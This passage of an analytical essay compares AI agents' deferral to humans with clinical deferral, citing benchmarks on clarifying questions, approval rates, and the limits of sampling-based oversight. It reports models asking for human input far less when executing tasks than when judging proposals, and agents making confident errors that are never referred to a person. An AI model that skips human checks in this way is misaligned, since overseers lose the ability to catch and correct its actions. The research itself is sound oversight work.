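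Claude Code stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of its stops. Only 11% were requests for approval before an action. On Anthropic's wider platform, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Clinical deferral follows the opposite pattern, reserving clinicians' time for the difficult cases.

Asking more often is useful only if the questions are good. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for users who leave some requirements unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model exceeded 5%. Across all models and tasks, only 24% of the questions were about something the user had left out, and 53% were about something the user had already stated.

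### Reasons to expect deferral to work

The best argument for deferral is that users know things the agent can't work out. Trinh and colleagues built a benchmark by removing or obscuring three to five details in each programming or database task, so that agents could almost never succeed without asking. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when it was given every detail. When it had to decide what to ask, it solved 39%, the best result of the four models tested.

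Here the human and the agent complement each other even if the human is the worse programmer, whereas no deferral rule could improve results for the radiologists and the two tuberculosis products.

Agents have also become much better at this. On the December 2026 leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, GPT-5.4 scores about 10, GPT-6 Astra 65 and the leading model 80. The leaderboard doesn't identify which of the benchmark's measures it uses, so these scores aren't comparable with the percentages above. Training can also help. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for useful questions and penalised irrelevant ones, it asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa.

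As in medicine, developers can measure many of the failures before anyone relies on the system. Pochampally used pairs of scenarios that differed in one feature, such as how costly a mistake would be. The model that agreed most often with the human judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, acted equally often in both scenarios of all 12 pairs that varied the stakes. A single agreement score would have hidden this, just as a high negative predictive value can hide missed cancers.

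### Reasons to expect it to fail

Confident errors are the most serious difficulty, because the agent never refers them to a person. A company could have people check a random sample of the actions its agent took without asking, as hospitals can with cleared examinations. As with missed cancers, about 300 checks with no serious error would be enough to set an upper limit of 1% on the rate of such errors. A limit of one in a million would take about 3 million checks, so sampling can't offer much reassurance about a rare disaster.

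Just as thresholds in medicine drift when a scanner changes, an agent's tendency to ask rather than act can change with the wording of a prompt. Pochampally presented the same decisions in five equivalent formats, and the share in which a model chose to act varied by 4 to 52.5 percentage points, depending on the model. The product around the model also matters. Scale Labs found that tuned instructions raised the success rate of OpenAI's Codex from 7% to 53%, but raised Claude Code's only from 3% to 15%. Each combination of model and product would therefore need its own test.

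Tests of whether an AI system defers to people should involve real actions. All ten models in Pochampally's study asked for human input less often when they carried out a task than when they judged a proposed action. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two tests differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear, but the result resembles the gap between simulated screening and live trials.

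People may also make the wrong decision when the agent does ask. Arbiters in London dismissed many of the model's correct flags, and users of agents may approve too many actions. Anthropic reports that new users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, so they were still watching to some extent.

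Clarifying questions from a model can make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants followed up on 40% of the model's responses when it had first asked clarifying questions and 54% when it had not. They also reported 30% of its errors when it had asked and 38% when it had not, though that difference could be due to chance.

One person may have to answer questions from many agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a human who can answer only one question at a time. In that case, whether an agent should ask or keep searching depends partly on what the other agents need, so a threshold for asking that works with one agent may overload a person supervising twenty.

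Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids the problem of dismissed warnings because the mentor chooses the action instead of reviewing a proposal. In theory, the mentor also need not be better than the agent. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes a proof that an agent can eventually earn the best possible reward with a mediocre mentor, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one.

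People will often want the agent to do work they can't do themselves, so they will approve plans instead of choosing actions. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may not recognise a dangerous series of actions, even one they would never take themselves. A person who knows less than the agent can also mislead it. In *PersonaCUABench*, an agent asked which year a request referred to, and all four simulated users named a year for which the website had no data. The agent failed all four times, although it had succeeded without asking.

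For the most dangerous actions, a fixed rule is therefore safer than relying on the agent's own confidence. Clinical systems already use some rules of this kind. DERM, for example, never assesses lesions on palms or soles, however clear the photograph. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its platform are irreversible. Requiring approval for all of them would mean one request for every 125 actions, provided the system can recognise irreversible actions.
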